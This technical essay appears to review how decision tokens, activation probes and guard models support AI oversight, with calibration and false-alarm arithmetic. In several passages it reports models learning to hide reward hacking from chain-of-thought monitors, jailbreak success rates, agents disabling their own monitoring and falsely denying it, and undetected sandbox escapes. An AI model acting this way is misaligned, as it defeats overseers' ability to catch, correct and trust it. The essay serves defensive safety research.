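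On two of the tasks, the reasoning stopped matching the behaviour even though the reward never depended on the reasoning. The models wrote plausible reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor reward made the mismatch worse on all three tasks. On the Python task, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to hide its cheating from the monitor and went back to it. This fits the account above, in which a penalty affects both the answer and the signal. Here the answer happened to change first.

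Adding the monitor reward raised the completeness scores on the Python and mathematics tasks while the monitor became less accurate, so judging reasoning by its appearance can be misleading. The experiments provide little evidence about how often models would start cheating unprompted, because the researchers had fine-tuned the Python model on examples of cheating and put hints about negative answers in the mathematics prompts.

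The coupling reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the same prompt:

reward = log P(output | own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | reasoning k) over all attempts k)

With two attempts, an output that has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's reasoning gets a reward of log(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. If the reasoning is generic and the output is equally likely in both cases, the reward is zero. The reward doesn't require labels for cheating. When it was added to the task and monitor rewards, the monitor's accuracy stayed much higher. Cheating disappeared on the Python task, never appeared on the mathematics task and became less common on the Lean task.

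Coupling can also repair a model that has already learned to fool its monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues started with such a model, which passed the visible Python tests by cheating 86% of the time. They trained it with a coupling reward focused on the least informative reasoning.

| | Cheating | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
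| Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After coupling training | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After training for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| After coupling training with no limit on changes to the output | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The limit penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which discouraged it from giving its reasoning a new private meaning. The coupling reward updated only the reasoning tokens, and the limit updated only the output tokens. The equivalent for a decision token would be to train the model on when to emit the token while holding fixed what it does afterwards.

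Cheating fell mostly because the model behaved better, not because it described the old behaviour more frankly. Anwar and colleagues swapped reasoning between the original and trained versions of the model and found that the trained version mainly wrote reasoning that the original would also have turned into correct code. Agreement between a token and behaviour can likewise rise because either the token or the behaviour has changed.

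### What remains in the activations

When written reasoning becomes misleading, the activations may still carry the missing information. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML 2026, trained open models with a joint reward for the task and for satisfying a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating, but linear probes on the residual stream during the reasoning still caught most of the cheating. This high recall alone doesn't make the probes good monitors, since a probe that flagged every answer would catch all the cheating. The result still fits the gradient argument that training changes the output but leaves much of the upstream state readable.

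The study also found that cheating made the states during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer. This suggests measuring the internal signal for a decision token at more than one position, since a probe fitted at one position could miss a change at another.

Coupling the text to the behaviour can also make the activations more informative. In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests and tried to predict from part of its reasoning whether its answer would be safe. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe answers) before and after training.

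| Requests from | Monitor reading the text | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The probe did better than the monitor in every row, both before and after training. The training also made unsafe answers less common on the first two benchmarks, so the cases to predict were slightly different afterward. On SORRY-Bench, where the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, both methods still gained about five points.

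### Training harm and refusal to move together

*HARC* (harmfulness and refusal coupling) tries to close the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Its main loss acts on the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. Let a be the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and b the similarity between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. With a target m, the loss is

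for harmful prompts: max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

for harmless prompts: max(0, a) + max(0, b)

Suppose the target m is 0.3, and a harmful prompt has a harm signal a of 0.4 and a refusal signal b of 0.1. The harm signal already exceeds the target, so the entire loss of 0.2 comes from the refusal signal, and training raises only the refusal signal. A second pair of terms does the same during the answer, in case the harm signal returns only then. Two further terms keep the model's output on harmless prompts close to the original and train it to write ordinary refusals such as "I'm sorry", without a decision token.

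The researchers trained small additions to the attention and MLP weights and left the output vectors unchanged, so the training had to change the states. The training acted on up to four layers in which the harmfulness and refusal directions were clearly distinct, such as layers 25 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Because the directions change during training, the researchers recomputed them every 200 steps and blended 30% of the new direction with 70% of the old one. After training, the two directions were much more similar in the chosen layers and in later layers, but had barely changed in earlier ones.

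The table compares the original models, models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and models trained with *HARC*. All numbers are percentages. The first row covers four kinds of jailbreak, including CodeAttack, which hides the request in code.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: original / ordinary / *HARC* | Qwen2.5-7B: original / ordinary / *HARC* |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed, average | 43.0 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 25.7 / 13.3 |
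| CodeAttack jailbreaks that succeed | 35.0 / 45.5 / 29.0 | 41.7 / 50.5 / 34.0 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts (XSTest) | 10.9 / 23.9 / 3.5 | 9.1 / 33.9 / 2.6 |
| Average score on general abilities | 66.8 / 64.7 / 67.0 | 71.4 / 63.0 / 71.7 |

*HARC* made the models refuse more jailbreaks and fewer harmless prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning did not. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps harmless outputs close to the original model's. That term could account for some of the difference in wrongly refused prompts.

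"Coupling" is also too strong a word for this loss. The loss trains both signals, a and b, to follow the same label but has no term that compares them, so they move together as far as that training generalises. A direct test of coupling would be to ablate the harmfulness direction in the trained model and check whether the refusal signal also falls.

CodeAttack suppresses both signals in the prompt, so the coupling terms have almost nothing to amplify. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, *HARC* cut the success rate of the other three kinds of attack to under 1%, but CodeAttack still worked 24% of the time. Anyone who can fine-tune the weights can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. *HARC* didn't test attacks designed by someone who knows the method.

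### Keeping a signal out of the reward

If a reward never depends on a token or a probe, training does not directly push that signal to become misleading. For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. But the policy is hard to keep. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

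*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, largely agrees with that assessment but describes a possibility that OpenAI's public evidence does not rule out. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a worrying goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader had marked it down only there, the model could have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its average monitorability score. Likewise, an average score would not reveal that training had separated a decision token from the state behind it on only a few rare requests. The review also notes that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models to graders in 8% of training episodes.

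Even a signal that stays out of the reward can change, for several reasons:

- Rewarding only the output can change the reasoning as well, an effect that Redwood Research calls spillover. The mathematics and Lean results are consistent with this.
- Training on text can be enough. Anwar and colleagues reproduced a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects and had read about a monitor. It then denied defects in reasoning that the monitor often misjudged, although no reward had acted on the reasoning. The monitor caught 40% of the deceptive replies, and 93% after coupling training.
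- Developers may use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this can put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning over many training runs.

A developer could leave the decision token's position out of the reinforcement-learning update. This stops the reward from changing w through that position, but h still changes as the model learns other things, so w · h can drift. The developer would need to measure the token again after training and perhaps recalibrate it.

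A probe's output is easier to keep out of the training objective than a token because the model never emits it. But a probe fitted before training can go out of date even if training doesn't optimize against it, which is why *HARC* had to keep recomputing its directions. Refitting the probe on new labelled examples would show whether the probe is out of date or the signal has disappeared.

Including the internal signal in training can help keep a token consistent with the state behind it. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector that reads activations can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate and the model stayed close to an honest starting point. A developer could similarly train a model's [refuse] token to match a harm probe, but their agreement would then result from the training and would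 no longer be independent evidence that either one is right.

A reasonable compromise would be to train the token on accurate labels, keep a probe out of the reward, and compare the token with the probe at every saved version of the model. But if the developer discards each version in which the two disagree, that selection becomes a form of training on both, and the comparison can lose its value. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep some prompts, and preferably one probe, out of the selection.

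## Decision tokens as signals for human oversight

An overseer, such as a company's safety team or an automatic filter, has to find the few exchanges that need attention among millions. Developers already use decision tokens for this, but the tokens usually come from a second model. A *guard model* is a language model fine-tuned to read a user's request, or another model's reply, and emit a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard, which Zhao and colleagues compared with Latent Guard, works this way.

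A guard model's verdict shows how a different network classifies the text, so it is not direct evidence of what the guarded model computes. Overseers therefore need to know how often the verdict is right and whether its probability is well calibrated.

### Calibration of verdict tokens

An operator can score the verdict with the two-token formula from the first section, with "unsafe" and "safe" in place of [refuse] and [respond]. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this score in nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. A guard is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.90 are right. They measured the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of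 each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a guard gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and 80 of them are right, the ECE is 15 percentage points. The table gives the average ECE for five of the guards, with the range across datasets in brackets.

| Guard model | ECE on users' requests | ECE on models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) |
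| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 22.0 (8.2–59.4) | 19.4 (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) |

Even the best averages are above 10 points, which usually counts as poor calibration. The models were typically overconfident. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90% and were wrong more often than that implies. The wide ranges are a bigger problem for an operator, because a correction fitted to one kind of traffic may not work for another.

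On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9 points. That F1 score implies that at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence could account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The rest must come from underconfidence on many of the prompts.

Liu and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples, worked best for replies. Contextual calibration worked better for requests. It estimates and corrects the guard's general bias towards one label, and needs no labelled examples. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more accurate, but it leaves the ranking of requests unchanged, so it cannot help the guard find harm it has missed.

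These guards date from 2024 or earlier. Operators of newer monitors often avoid the calibration problem by choosing a threshold on sample traffic instead of treating the score as a probability. The threshold then has to keep working when the traffic changes.

### Activation probes in deployed systems

Running a guard model on every exchange takes a lot of computation. A probe adds very little because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

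Their system protects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final logit = 0.55 · (probe's logit) + 0.45 · (second model's logit)

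In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that worked on all eight target questions.

Google has also deployed probes to guard Gemini against misuse in cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, and found that the two had different weaknesses.

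| | Probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash had a slightly lower error than the probe (2.04% against 2.64%) on an overall measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Using the probe's result when it was clear and sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe's design mattered a great deal. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal.

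The most recent comparison favours the probe more strongly. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI, and compared it with the language model Kimi K3, which read the text. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers divided long agent sessions into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

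Part of this lead probably comes from the probe's training. The probe learned from over a million chunks labelled by the same multi-step procedure as the test chunks, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. On isolated requests about cyberattacks, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

In the same work, with the thresholds fixed, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests. A false-alarm rate measured on one workload can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten on another.

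### Alarms when harm is rare

False alarms matter so much because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a decision token correctly flags 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are not. The token would correctly flag 95 requests and wrongly flag 9,999, so only 0.9% of the flagged requests would be harmful. A person who spent one minute on each would need 168 hours to check them all.

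A second signal of the same quality can help a great deal, depending on how its errors relate to those of the first.

| When the system raises an alarm | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token flags the request | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both signals flag it, and their errors are independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both flag it, and the second repeats a tenth of the token's false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
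| Both flag it, and they err on the same requests | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either signal flags it, and their errors are independent | 99.75 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. An alarm from the token multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, and an independent second alarm multiplies them by 95 again. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the first alarm raises them to about 0.0095 and the second to about 0.90, which is a probability of 47%.

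An operator could also cut false alarms by raising the threshold on the token alone. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, the token would catch about 60 of the 100 harmful requests at a threshold that allows only 100 false alarms per million. Requiring both independent signals to raise an alarm catches 90 with the same number of false alarms, and adding their scores before applying a threshold catches about 97. This helps explain why Cunningham and colleagues combine the two logits instead of requiring two separate alarms.

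Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a guard model is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the requests are harmful, a verdict of 0.90 means a 90% probability that the request is harmful. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same verdict means a probability of about 0.09%.

When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even at the low false-alarm rates reported. If one coding session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe on Beam caught every harmful session, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, given its false-alarm rate of 0.56%. Anthropic's system flags about 500 exchanges per million. If 100 of every million were harmful, at most a fifth of its flags could be correct.

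### Why a token and a probe may fail together

The 47% figure holds only if the two signals make independent errors among harmless requests and, separately, among harmful ones. A token and a probe in the same model are unlikely to meet this condition fully. Both depend on states from the same early layers, so if the model mistakes a malware request written as a poem for a harmless one, neither has a harm signal to use. In the *HARC* measurements, hiding a request in code suppressed both the harm signal and the refusal signal in the prompt.

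Training can add shared errors. If a developer trains the token and the probe on the same labelled requests, both can learn to react to words such as "kill", and both will flag the question about a frozen Linux process. The probe's position also matters, because a probe in a late layer or after the token may detect little more than the token.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different errors. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a small classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. However, the probe read Claude's activations while the classifiers were separate networks, so the result is weak evidence of how a token and a probe within one network would behave. The lower correlation also does not mean that the probe's scores were independent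 of the classifier's.

An operator can measure how dependent the two signals' errors are by counting how often both flag the same harmless request. If each signal wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, 10,000 such requests would produce about one joint false alarm if the errors were independent, and about ten if the second signal repeated a tenth of the first signal's errors. The test needs a large sample because these counts are so small.

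### Using disagreement as an alarm

If the signals are at least partly independent, their disagreements are informative. The table uses a [refuse] token and a harm probe at the end of the user's instruction.

| [refuse] token | Harm probe | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model recognises harm and is about to refuse |
| Low | High | The model recognises harm but is about to answer, or the probe is reacting to alarming words |
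| High | Low | The model is refusing a harmless request or one it cannot answer, or the probe is out of date |
| Low | Low | The request is harmless, or an attack has hidden the harm from both |

The second row includes the cases a safety team most wants to find, the harmful requests that a model recognises and answers anyway. But a single disagreement is weak evidence that a request is harmful. If the two signals are independent and as accurate as assumed above, then in every million requests the probe would flag about 4.75 harmful ones that the token missed, along with 9,899 harmless ones. Only about one in 2,000 of these disagreements would involve a harmful request, a much smaller share than among the requests the token itself flags.

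Disagreement is therefore more useful for monitoring a system than for judging a single request. The same two signals would disagree on about 2.0% of requests. In a sample of 100,000, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 0.04 percentage points, so a rise to 2.5% after an update would be a clear sign that something had changed. The cause might be new traffic, a drifting probe, or a reward that decoupled the token from the model's internal computation. Running the old and new models on the same prompts would rule out new traffic, and refitting the probe would help distinguish the other two causes.

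A safety team could also send a sample of disagreements to a stronger classifier and have a person review the ones it doesn't filter out. Kramár and colleagues escalate cases where the probe is uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues escalate those where its score is high. Neither system escalates cases because of disagreement, and combining the scores can hide it. With Anthropic's weights, a probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −3 give a final logit of 0.85, the same as if both had been 0.85. An operator who wants to study disagreements has to store the two scores separately.

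### Models that report on themselves

Someone still has to interpret the score that a token or a probe provides. Some researchers instead train models to describe their own misbehaviour. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to confess after a task if they had broken their instructions or policies. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to call a tool named report_scheming when they scheme, that is, pursue a hidden aim against the user's wishes. Golchin and Wetter (2026) write in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that this training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did.

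A confession comes after the work is finished, so it can help an investigation but cannot prevent the harm, whereas a call to a reporting tool can come while there is still time to act. The call is also a decision token, so an overseer can read its probability without waiting for the model to emit it. The probability of a report at any step is the probability of the call token times the probability that the reporting tool's name follows. As with the red flag token, this probability might be informative even if the agent rarely makes the call.

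The earlier analysis of incentives applies directly to such training. Suppose an accurate report earns a reward of 1, but the developer takes away a task reward of 2 because the agent has admitted to cheating. The agent would lose more than it gained by admitting it, so training would favour silence. To keep the reports honest, the developer has to reward accuracy and ensure that admitting to cheating doesn't lower the agent's total reward.

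Golchin and Wetter tested what models do with a reporting tool they haven't been trained to use. They gave four reasoning models 150 cases designed to provoke misbehaviour: following a planted hint to an answer, exploiting an apparently leaked answer, or tailoring advice to a personal trait such as the user's age. The models could open a channel to an AI or human monitor and file a report. GPT-5 then judged from each full session whether a report had been warranted.

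| Instruction about the tools | Reports as a share of warranted cases, on average |
|---|---|
| Use them if needed | about 16% |
| Make at least one call | about 87% |
| Your evaluation depends on making at least one call | about 147% |

A share above 100% means the models also filed reports on sessions where the judge found nothing wrong, so these figures are not detection rates. Pressure to report made reports more common but less reliable. Under the second instruction, gpt-oss-120b reported about 72% of cases, although only about 57% warranted it. If each report came from a different session, at least 35% of clean sessions (15 of every 43) led to a false alarm.

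Golchin and Wetter state that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. They seem to mean the severity the models gave in their reports, because in one of the paper's examples the judge rated a case high and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported it as low. An overseer who sorted reports by severity would have put that case near the bottom. Given a choice of monitors, the models mostly picked the AI monitor or a junior human and almost never the most senior one.

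Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rates to unwillingness, because all four models are good at using tools. But a model must also recognise its behaviour as wrong before it can report it, and a model that follows a planted hint may not represent this as misbehaviour. Activations could help to distinguish unwillingness from a failure to recognise misbehaviour. If a probe for misbehaviour scored high when the model did not report it, the model would resemble those that recognise harm and answer anyway. Golchin and Wetter compared the reports only with the judge's reading of the session, and they used the models through an online service, so they had no activations to examine.

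### A false denial and harder monitoring

An agent's own account of its actions can mislead an overseer who relies on it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work. One had switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's connection to a monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

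Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The false statement could have been a lie or a mistake about what the agent had done earlier. A probe might help distinguish the two if it could detect from the activations during the denial that the monitor was gone. The denial was ordinary text, not a trained decision token, but a token for "I have changed the monitoring" would come from the same network under the same pressures, so it could be wrong in the same way.

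The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in December 2026 that models in general are becoming harder to oversee. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

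The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an experiment in which AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

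This kind of monitor reads an agent's tool calls, the most visible form of its decisions. The experiment therefore shows that emitted calls may reveal little when each one looks harmless. It did not test whether the probabilities of those calls, or the activations behind them, would have revealed more.

AISI also found that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. As this limit rises, more of the computation behind a decision token can happen without appearing in the text, so overseers have more reason to check the token against the model's activations.

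Models may also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. So if researchers find that a model's decision tokens agree with its activations in a test, that agreement may not hold in ordinary use. To check, they would have to repeat the measurement on real traffic or on prompts the model does not recognise as a test.

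### The case for tokens and the case against

The best argument for decision tokens is that they are available everywhere and require almost no extra computation. The model computes the token's probability anyway, so the overseer needs neither a second network nor access to the activations. Even a small probe can reduce output. Running the probe on the same graphics processors as Beam reduced it by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and cutting the loss to 0.6% required one additional processor. Requiring a model to begin every reply with [refuse] or [respond] also produces a reading in every run, whereas the model may not use a reporting tool.

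People who don't work for the developer can understand such a token and check it against what the model does next. Operators can adjust its threshold for each kind of user or risk, which was the appeal of the SORRYDAVE proposal. The token may also be as accurate as a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with the model's own output confidence for detecting false statements, and confidence did as well or better in every model with more than 410 million parameters. Probes had the advantage of flagging a problem before the model wrote anything, and the study recommends combining the two methods. A trained token at the start of the reply would offer nearly the same advantage.

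The best argument against relying on decision tokens for oversight is that they are part of the model's output, which training acts on. A reward could therefore decouple a token from the model's internal computation, so that the model stops emitting it in exactly the rare cases the overseer cares about. A [refuse] token also gives no warning when a model recognises harm but answers anyway. In long agent sessions, a token at the first position is out of date as soon as the task changes.

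Probes avoid only some of these problems. They can fail on unfamiliar text, as the averaging probe did on long prompts. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would withstand a model that deliberately tries to evade it. The same network produces both the token and the activations, so a sufficiently capable model might learn to make both misleading. When the stakes are high, an overseer also needs records that the model does not write. In the OpenAI case, for example, comparing the program before and after the agent's work would have shown that the monitor was missing, whatever the agent said.
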